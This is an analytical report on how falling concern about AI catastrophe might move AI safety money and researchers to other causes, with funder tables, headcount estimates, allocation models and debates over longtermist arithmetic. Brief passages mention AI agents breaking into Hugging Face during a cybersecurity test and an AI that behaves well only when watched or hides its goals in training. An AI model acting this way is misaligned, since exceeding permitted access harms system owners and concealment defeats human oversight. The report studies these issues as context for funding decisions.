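# Would lower concern about AI risk move safety researchers and funding to other problems?

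## What the question asks, and how large the field is now

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field run experiments on AI models to learn how the models behave and why. Others draft laws, advise governments, train newcomers or decide who gets grants. The field's central risk is that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Concern about this risk drew many of these people, and much of their funding, to the field.

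In a July 2026 public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, described how that might happen. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Once AI systems do that research, their abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to the catastrophe, and some estimates are high. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

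Much of the money in AI safety comes from people who considered whether it would do more good spent on another problem, such as malaria. By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), AI safety is one of about a dozen cause areas in which Coefficient Giving makes grants. A cause area is a problem that donors and job-seekers treat as one option among several.

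People who choose in this way consider how crowded a problem is, because the more money and work it already receives, the less any addition is likely to achieve. They care about marginal value, the good that one more dollar or worker would do, rather than the average value of everything spent so far. A field with a strong record may have little use for another donor if its best projects are already funded. Money and workers can also differ in marginal value within the same field. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and the main limit on the funder's own impact is staff time. The post is a grantmaker's view of its own field and also recruits for it, but it suggests that skilled people are now scarcer than money.

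If concern fell, some of those people and some of that money might go elsewhere. Reallocation means that existing money or people move from one problem to another. Other changes can look similar in the records. Coefficient Giving is expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in the same year as its AI grants, so the increases in those budgets don't come from AI safety. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, now runs its AI safety grants under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI", so anyone who searched for the old name would mistake the name change for a decline.

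### Concern rose in 2026

The question is hypothetical, because concern about AI risk has recently risen. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. That same month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

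A majority of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) adds that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, and that they worry about jobs but welcome scientific advances. These polls are only loosely related to the field's resources. Survey respondents don't award the grants, and a person can want slower development to protect jobs while giving hardly any weight to the risk that AI destroys humanity.

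The funders' own views matter more here, and they have shifted in the same direction. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI sooner than before, citing rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and revenue growth at the leading companies.

### Three ways for concern to fall

"Reduced concern" covers beliefs that would push people in different directions.

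If AI proves less powerful than people feared, or the dangerous kind turns out to be decades away, the money for safety work may shrink along with the reason for giving it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the frontier companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and of Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, depend heavily on AI. Another commenter wondered whether this matters, since safety funding would be worth much less in such a world anyway. Valuations could also crash without the technology being weak, for instance if a government closed a company. If AI safety grants fell after a crash, the missing money would not necessarily have gone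 to other causes such as malaria, because much of it might no longer exist. A mere delay might change less, since Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

AI might also become as powerful as people fear but turn out to be easy to keep under human direction. AI companies and the donors who hold their shares would then stay rich, while research on control would lose its urgency. But it would still matter whom the AI obeys and what that person wants. The field already takes this seriously. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that memos urging more emphasis on "risks from aligned AI" were heavily upvoted at a meeting of the field's leaders. Aligned AI is, roughly, AI that pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Good news about control could therefore move researchers to a related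 AI problem rather than to other cause areas.

The last possibility fits the word "concern" less well. A person may still believe in the danger, or even raise their risk estimate, and yet conclude that outside work cannot reduce it. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development, and asks for help building them. A pessimist could see the same lack as a reason to give up. The pessimist would expect the next grant to achieve less, which weakens the case for making it just as a lower risk estimate would. But if a catastrophe is near and nobody can prevent it, projects that pay off in forty years lose their point as well, and help that reaches people this year looks better by comparison.

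### What people could do instead

A donor or researcher who becomes less concerned about AI risk could turn to an unrelated problem, such as malaria or the treatment of farm animals. Donors can move their money to another problem with little loss, and several AI safety funders already support other causes. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also supports animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises gifts from Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz, added rounds of $2m to $4m each for climate change and animal welfare this year. Researchers lose more by changing subject, whether in money, time or quality of work. Somebody who has spent six years studying the internal workings of language models would have to retrain to become a malaria specialist.

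Moving to another AI problem would be a smaller change than leaving AI altogether. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin supports work on loss of control, but also on cybersecurity, the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development. One of its grantees could stop working on loss of control and keep the same funder. Whether that person has left AI safety depends on how one defines the field, so it is best to count these moves separately from moves to malaria or animal welfare.

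People could also take ordinary jobs and donors could keep their money, in which case AI safety would lose resources and no other cause would gain any. Ordinary jobs may strongly attract technical staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for top talent, which suggests these people could earn high salaries elsewhere.

Researchers could also stay in the field, some because they think a smaller risk still deserves the effort, others because they like the work or have a contract. Long grants make staying easier. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70m over two years for the research laboratory Redwood Research. If the donors changed their minds next spring but those grants ran their full terms, it would take years to affect salaries.

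### The money

Manifund keeps a public table of the main philanthropic funders, last updated in November 2026. Its rows add up to roughly $0.57bn for 2025 and $1.85bn expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What stands behind the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its planned spending on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
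| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A plan, with over $60m in hand by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mostly estimates and projections |

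Some dollars appear in more than one row. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2m into the first round of a newer scheme, Lightcone Commons. Manifund does not expect the overlaps to change the overall picture.

The totals depend more on which causes are counted. The $409m for 2025 consists of $324m from a fund for AI and $85m from one for global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund describes the $1bn for 2026 as an allocation "to catastrophic risks", which include pandemics as well as AI. But Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1bn this year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150m by September. Its 2025 figure on that narrower definition was $351m. The public grants database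 also omits a $160m grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation. The 2025 total is probably about right, but the 2026 total is a forecast, and several of its larger parts are targets that may not be met.

By rough estimates, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026, and Moskovitz is also giving $29m through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year. The effect of lower concern on philanthropic funding therefore depends largely on what two donors and their advisers would do.

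The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, most government spending on AI safety, and political money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force before the US midterm elections. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams. These hopes are not commitments, so a fall in concern could stop the money before it arrives.

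### The people

The newest published headcount for the whole field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. McAleese searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, and added up the results.

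Readers of the analysis found both undercounts and overcounts. It covers people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses academics who do similar research under another name. McAleese counted 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Staff inside the companies are even harder to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

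The true number is probably higher now, because funding has grown so much. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

MATS, a research training programme, commissioned a fuller count in the spring of 2026, and a contractor who worked on it described the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). One person held senior positions at four organisations. Other organisations worked only partly on AI safety. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, also covers biosecurity, climate and global health, and the contractor estimated that 10% to 25% of its money and effort went to AI. The contractor expects such mixed organisations to become far more common. One of them could steer next year's students from AI to pandemics without anyone changing employer,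 and a count of staff at AI safety organisations would miss the change.

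## Whether a smaller risk would still justify the field

Someone who lowers their estimate of AI risk has a reason to spend less on AI safety. How much less depends on what else the money could fund and on how quickly good projects run out in each field.

Take a donor with a fixed budget and two problems, A and B. Each problem has a weight, w, which is the risk estimate times the stakes (how much harm the catastrophe would do) times the tractability (how much of the danger a given effort removes). Crowding lowers the value of the next dollar. If x is the amount a problem already receives, that value is

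w · x^(−η)

The parameter η (eta) sets how fast returns fall as spending grows. Doubling spending reduces the value of the next dollar by about 29% if η = 0.5, by half if η = 1, and by three quarters if η = 2.

As long as the next dollar would do more good on A than on B, the donor gains by moving money to A. At the best split the two values are equal, which gives

x_A / x_B = (w_A / w_B)^(1/η)

Grantmakers do reason this way. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes equalising marginal returns as one of two frameworks behind the global health grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

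Now let AI have a weight of 15 and everything else together a weight of 5. The donor's risk estimate for AI then falls by four fifths, which takes AI's weight down to 3. (The Future Fund, a former grantmaker, used 15%, 7% and 3% as markers for its own risk estimate.)

| How fast returns fall | AI's best share at weight 15 | AI's best share at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 | 95% | 20% |
| η = 0.5 | 90% | 26% |
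| η = 1 | 75% | 37.5% |
| η = 2 | 63% | 44% |

The same change of mind cuts the field's budget by less than a third if returns fall fast (η = 2) and by more than two thirds if they fall slowly (η = 0.5). When returns fall fast, each problem has only a few excellent projects, and the donor should fund those whatever the exact weights. When they fall slowly, the problem with the higher weight is still the better use of money even after receiving most of it, so a change in the ranking moves a lot of money.

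### How fast returns fall, and what crowding adds

The value of η depends on the mix of projects available. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, an EA Forum post, shows that if ways to spend money follow a Pareto distribution, with very few superb options and a great many mediocre ones, returns follow exactly the formula above.

In that pattern, η is low when projects are similar and high when the best ones are much better than the rest. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for the charities that GiveWell recommends and η = 1 as its general default for grantmaking.

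In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed that research follows a "law of logarithmic returns", which amounts to η = 1. In drug development, for example, new approvals in the United States accumulated at a roughly steady pace while spending grew exponentially. He expects the law to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and he cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square-root pattern (η = 0.5) in young fields. AI safety is young, so the rows of the table with the larger swings may describe it better. But Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, which is a rough proxy for progress, and none of these figures comes from AI safety. Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, thought that returns in the best causes were unlikely to fall fast enough to justify spreading money widely.

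A small donor's gift hardly changes x, so their choice is starker. Suppose η = 1 and the world still splits its money 75 to 25 after AI's weight has dropped to 3. The next dollar then does five times as much good outside AI, and a small donor should give nothing to AI safety until the large donors have shifted their money. The formula also leaves out what researchers lose by changing subject.

Crowding multiplies the effect of a lower risk estimate. With η = 1, a risk five times smaller in a field ten times larger makes the next dollar worth one fiftieth as much. Tenfold growth is realistic. In the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel guessed that fewer than a hundred people worked on the long-term technical and governance problems of AI, and McAleese counted about 1,100 in 2025, though the two figures use different definitions. Even someone whose risk estimate hasn't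 changed since 2018 should therefore expect a new recruit to add much less now than one did then, unless the work has become more tractable. It may have, because researchers can now experiment on powerful models.

Crowding also limits how many people leave. As they go, the next dollar regains some of its value, which gives those who still put some weight on the risk more reason to stay. This effect is weaker if x should stand for all the research done so far, because a smaller budget next year doesn't reduce that total.

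In the example, AI's weight fell in exact proportion to the risk estimate, which is too steep a drop for very high estimates. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Moving computing power from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of shift cuts it to 14%. The starting risk is a third as large, but the benefit falls by only about half, from 24 percentage points to 11. Safety research roughly halves the underlying hazard in both cases, but at 75% some of the failures it prevents would have made no difference, because another failure would have followed. Gan assumed the starting probabilities, so the result is evidence about how the benefit scales with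 risk, not about how large the risk is. It also matters little to people whose initial estimate was 5%, since at low levels the benefit does shrink almost in proportion to the risk.

### When the arguments for the field look weak

A risk estimate can fall because the world changes or because somebody examines the reasons behind it, as Garfinkel did when many people were considering careers in AI safety. He accepted that AI would probably transform the world but pointed out that people may be unable to influence an important event. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could have done very little to improve its effects on people today.

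Garfinkel also doubted the best-known story of an AI accident, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that story, a single system leaps far ahead of all others, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and pursues it literally, with disastrous results. He objected that machine learning developers tend to shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, rather than afterwards, and that systems can learn things nobody could spell out, such as how to recognise a face. He concluded that the published arguments were "not decisive".

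If so, weak arguments could have steered a good deal of money and many careers. Garfinkel thought nobody might notice, because AI is fun to talk about, sceptical experts rarely wrote detailed rebuttals, and work on the distant future gets little feedback. He suggested watching for "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its stated reasons change.

He still supported the field's growth. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, so a plausible path to such impact was enough to put AI safety "head and shoulders above most areas", even though w in the model was uncertain. Hardly anyone was working on the problem either, so x was tiny.

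Two years later, Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He felt that something had gone wrong in how the community formed its views, though he wasn't sure what. He still regarded the field as a high priority, and because it had been so neglected in 2017, he was not confident that it had received too much attention. Another participant remembered the period differently, and thought that few people had changed their minds and that newcomers with other views had joined.

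The facts behind both parts of Garfinkel's case have since changed. The field is no longer tiny, which weakens the argument that it is neglected. But people who worry about accidents no longer have to rely on the paperclip thought experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but the AI systems did damage their developers didn't intend.

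### Whether a 1% risk is enough

People in the field often respond to lower risk estimates by saying that even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone would justify the work. The Stanford economist Charles Jones agrees, telling Gilson (2026) that "even if the probability is 1%", people would accept economically large measures to reduce it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10m that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He then models how much a society should consume now and how much it should spend to lower a one-time extinction risk about ten years away. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no value to future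 generations.

| What changes from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |

When the risk falls from 2% to 0.5%, the best level of spending falls by a little under two thirds. If the risk falls far enough, the best level is zero. This can't happen in the earlier model, where the first dollar spent on any problem is enormously valuable. In Jones's model that dollar has a limited value, so people do better to consume it when the risk is small enough. His approximate formula puts this threshold at a risk of about a third of 1%. Some spending would therefore still be worthwhile after a fivefold fall from 2%, to 0.4%, but not after a fivefold fall from 1%, to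 0.2%.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a range of values for the other inputs. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was zero in 33% of the runs. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. The effectiveness of spending is the most uncertain input, since there is no record of how spending hundreds of billions of dollars would affect AI safety.

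The sums involved are far larger than the field's funding. One percent of US GDP is more than $310bn a year, according to Gilson, while philanthropists expect to give AI safety about $1.85bn in 2026. If Jones is roughly right, a fall from 2% to 0.5% would still leave the world spending much too little.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates into a 17% chance over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They describe a ten-year programme for the US government that would cost less than $400bn, of which up to $10bn might go to AI safety and governance. If the programme cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.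 Valued at $7m each and steeply discounted because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646bn.

The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement, and their best guess is 0.5 points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points. Lower concern about AI alone would probably not stop it from breaking even, because most of the money goes to pandemics. But the overall result doesn't establish that the AI part pays for itself.

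### What else the money could do

Both studies compare safety spending with ordinary consumption and value an American life at millions of dollars. Donors who choose between causes can save lives for much less. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A project can easily be worthwhile for a government willing to spend $7m to save a life, but not for a donor who could save one for $5,000.

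The catastrophe programme looks less impressive by that standard. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 each. With the more hopeful cut of 0.5 points, the cost would be $16,000 each. The AI part could do better. Its $10bn would match bed nets if it lowered the decade's risk by 0.04 points. Ord's estimate for AI works out at roughly 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove about 4% of the risk, or about 20% if the risk were five times smaller.

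The same holds for a single worker. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the field's effort removes 5% of the risk, that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and that a worker costs $5m over a decade.

- With a 1% risk and a field of 1,100 people, one more worker saves about 5,200 lives in expectation, at about $950 each. That is five times better than bed nets.
- With a 0.2% risk, the cost rises to about $4,800 a life, roughly a tie.
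- With a 0.2% risk and a field of 11,000 people, it is about $48,000 a life, and bed nets do almost ten times as much good.

The guess that a doubling would remove 5% of the risk matters as much as the risk estimate. If a doubling removed only 0.5%, bed nets would already be a better use of money at a 1% risk, even with the field at today's size. So a 1% risk can be enough to justify the field, but a donor also needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce that risk.

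### Counting future generations

These sums include only people alive now. Many supporters of the field are longtermists, who hold that the fate of future generations matters enormously, so they would put the stakes much higher. Bostrom, for example, argued that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. If the stakes are that high, even a risk far below 1% would justify the field.

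The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic behind such claims. His paper *High risk, low reward* begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of human life at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. In this model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f · v, whatever r is, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future that the work protects, and the two effects cancel exactly.

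A general fall in risk would thus leave the case for the work unchanged, so long as the same effort still removed the same fraction of the risk. If later centuries are better than this one, a lower risk strengthens the case. When value grows linearly over the centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century of present life if the risk is 20% per century, and fifty centuries if it is 0.2%.

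The result is different if only the estimated risk from AI falls, because the other risks stay the same. Suppose AI adds 15% to the risk in every century and everything else adds 5%. Removing a fraction f of this century's AI risk is then worth 0.75 · f · v. If AI adds only 3%, the value is 0.375 · f · v, so a fivefold fall in AI risk halves the value of the work. But if AI endangers only the present century, the value also falls fivefold, because lower AI risk no longer makes later centuries safer.

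Many defenders of the field think existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If this "time of perils" hypothesis is true, reducing risk now would protect a very long future, which would make the work extremely valuable. Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis could rescue the longtermist case, but he considers it poorly supported.

Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to cut its risk to less than two in a million per century, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Even the tiny reduction would therefore be a huge achievement, and most of it would depend on people not yet born.

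Thorstad also reworked a published estimate of what a $250bn programme against biological threats would cost per year of life saved. One version of the original estimate was $18 to $50. He added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, since people saved from a pandemic may still die of something else, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he counted only the reduction in the present century's risk, it was $35,000 to $100,000. With an overall risk of 1% per century, that range drops to $1,800 to $5,000, still well above the roughly $100 at which GiveWell's best charities save a year of life.

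His last correction is that estimates of the stakes often assume the Earth, or the galaxy, will hold as many people as it can support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and if they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Extinction would still be terrible, but the number of lives at stake would be a few times the present population instead of millions of times.

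*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepts much of this but argues that it doesn't matter. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever become nearly safe from extinction, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills it first, the work is a hundred times less valuable. But if the future might hold 10^30 people or more, dividing the work's value by a hundred, or even by a million, doesn't change the conclusion. For this argument to hold, Thorstad's critics need only a small probability that he is wrong about the size of the future.

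One commenter on the reply thought the argument now relied on extra assumptions, notably a technology that removes all other risks, and that these would put off many people, including funders. Another saw no reason why the probability of a payoff shouldn't keep shrinking as the payoff grows, as it often does in ordinary life.

The reply also doesn't show that AI safety should take priority over work on other existential risks. If the future is so valuable that no discount matters, then preventing an engineered pandemic that could end humanity is astronomically valuable too. The value of the future is part of both problems' weights, so it cancels out of the ratio w_A/w_B, leaving the risk and tractability of each. A longtermist who cuts their estimate of AI risk from 10% to 1% may still rank AI above malaria, yet have good reason to move money from AI to biosecurity.

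### Work that does harm, or that companies would do anyway

Some people in and around the field doubt that safety work is useful, which this report has assumed so far. Talk about the power of advanced AI may have encouraged the founding of the companies that now race to build it. Safety research can also give decision-makers a false sense of security. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can make models more capable, and that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research.

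If bad safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, that harm shrinks along with the risk. The benefit shrinks too, so work that was worthwhile on balance stays worthwhile. But other harms, such as delays to useful medicines, stay the same size while the benefit shrinks, so work that causes them could be justified at a 10% risk but not at 1%.

Another objection is that AI companies would do much of the safety work without charitable funding. Companies lose money when their models cause scandals, lawsuits or new regulation, so they have a commercial reason to fund safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. When a charity pays for research the companies wanted anyway, the companies can spend less of their own money on it. On this view, the charity adds almost no safety and frees some money for the AI race. The Hugging Face break-in gave companies more reason to fund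 safety, so this objection is stronger now than it was a few years ago.

A stronger version of the argument holds that some safety work on today's models does more harm than good. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety effort; the failures then become rarer and the alarm fades. Researchers who prevent small, visible failures may therefore delay the laws or treaties that would prevent large ones. But this response cannot correct a danger that stays hidden until it is too late, such as an AI system that behaves well only while people are watching.

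If concern fell and safety work were cut, failures might multiply and bring the concern back. The companies' own safety spending also depends on alarm, and they would probably do less in a calmer world. The objection that charities are paying for work that would happen anyway is therefore strongest when concern is high.

The objection is also weaker for some kinds of safety work than for others. Companies have little reason to pay for methods to verify an international treaty, campaigns for stricter laws, or long-shot research on systems that don't exist yet. Even inside a company, a researcher who cares about catastrophe may do the job better than someone hired to improve a safety score, who might hide a problem instead of fixing it. So the objection mostly favours moving money within AI safety, towards work that companies have little reason to fund.

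### Benefits without a catastrophe

The field's defenders also argue that the work can be justified without counting the risk of extinction, because efforts to prevent the worst disasters often prevent smaller ones. Shulman and Thornley apply this argument to pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it would be worth paying up to $32bn a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Their proposed measures cost less than that and, they think, would reduce the chance by more.

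AI safety may have benefits of this kind too. Methods that stop a model from deceiving its users or breaking into computers are useful whether or not a later model could take over the world. In the allocation model, these benefits are a part of w that does not change when the risk estimate falls. If they account for 3 of AI's original 15 points, a fivefold fall in the risk lowers the weight to 5.4 instead of 3, and with η = 1 AI's best share is 52% instead of 37.5%.

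Nobody has shown how large that part is. It is also the part that companies have the most reason to pay for, since customers want reliable models and will choose a product that doesn't mislead them. A donor should subtract whatever the companies would have done anyway. That leaves protection for people who aren't the companies' customers, such as the owners of computers that an AI agent breaks into. Companies will pay for that only as far as courts, regulators or public anger make them.

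## What funders and researchers say would change their minds

A donor who compares causes by marginal value could announce in advance which risk estimate would lead them to move their money. The FTX Future Fund came close to doing this in September 2022. It offered prizes of up to $1.5m for arguments that changed its view of AI, because a mistake in that view would affect how it spent "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his own estimates and how far an entrant would have to shift them to win. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly as computer programs that could do any job a person can do, for $25 an hour or less.

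| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 prize for moving it to | $1.5m prize for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Beckstead offered a fixed prize for halving an estimate or slightly more than doubling it. He offered no fixed prize for smaller changes because they would be harder to recognise and their consequences for the fund's work would be less clear. He offered the same amount for a convincing case that AGI was far off as for one that people could control it.

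He didn't say how much money each change would move. In the earlier allocation example with η = 1, a fall from 15% to 7% lowers AI's best share of the budget from 75% to 58%, which moves about $17m of every $100m. A fall from 15% to 3% moves $37.5m. If the fund really had hundreds of millions at stake, $500,000 was a small amount to spend on finding out.

Some of that money might have stayed in AI anyway. Beckstead strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: the concern with AI was "a misguided sideshow", the fund should concentrate on AI even more, or it should work on "entirely different aspects of the problem".

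Entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit they were wrong. The fund therefore arranged for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, to read a selection of the entries. If they thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the staff had refused it, the fund would pay at least $200,000. But the superforecasters had no say over the grants, and Beckstead's colleagues and donors did not necessarily share his numbers. FTX went bankrupt within two months, before any judging, so nobody found out whether the fund would have acted on a winning argument.

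### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote about either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts. An essay could do well without changing anyone's central estimate, for instance by showing which further research was worth doing.

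Before reading the entries, the judges, all employees of the funder, put the probability of the catastrophe at anywhere from about 5% to about 50%. At least one judge was already below the Future Fund's 7% threshold, and at least one was above its 35% threshold. A funder like this has no single risk estimate that could fall past a threshold, so its grants depend on whose estimate counts and on how staff with different estimates agree on a budget.

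*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, September 2023) named six winners out of 135 entries. Most of them argued that AI poses less risk or that advanced AI will arrive later. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher than they were. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control. David Wheaton put the chance that a model would by default hide its real goals during training at under 1%, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

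Some readers took the list of winners as a sign that the funder was losing interest in AI. Schukraft replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest was meant to find the best challenges to the funder's outlook, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. The judges had also rewarded some essays for their clear arguments, even though they rejected the conclusions.

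The funder's AI grants grew after the contest. Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and by 2026 it was committing more than twice that in a single month. This growth doesn't show that the staff ignored the sceptics who won prizes, because the grants might have grown faster without the contest. A judge could also have lowered an estimate in 2023 and raised it again later because AI advanced quickly.

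The funder's whole budget was also growing. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the same funder would give $4.5bn to GiveWell's recommendations between 2026 and 2028, including $2bn for an expanded malaria programme. When a budget grows this fast, a cause can receive more money while its priority falls, so AI's share is more informative than the amount. For every dollar the funder gave to biosecurity, it gave about $5.60 to AI safety in 2024 and $5.40 in 2025, so the ratio hardly changed while both budgets doubled. A lower estimate of AI risk ought to reduce that ratio, although a shortage of good biosecurity projects could hide the effect.

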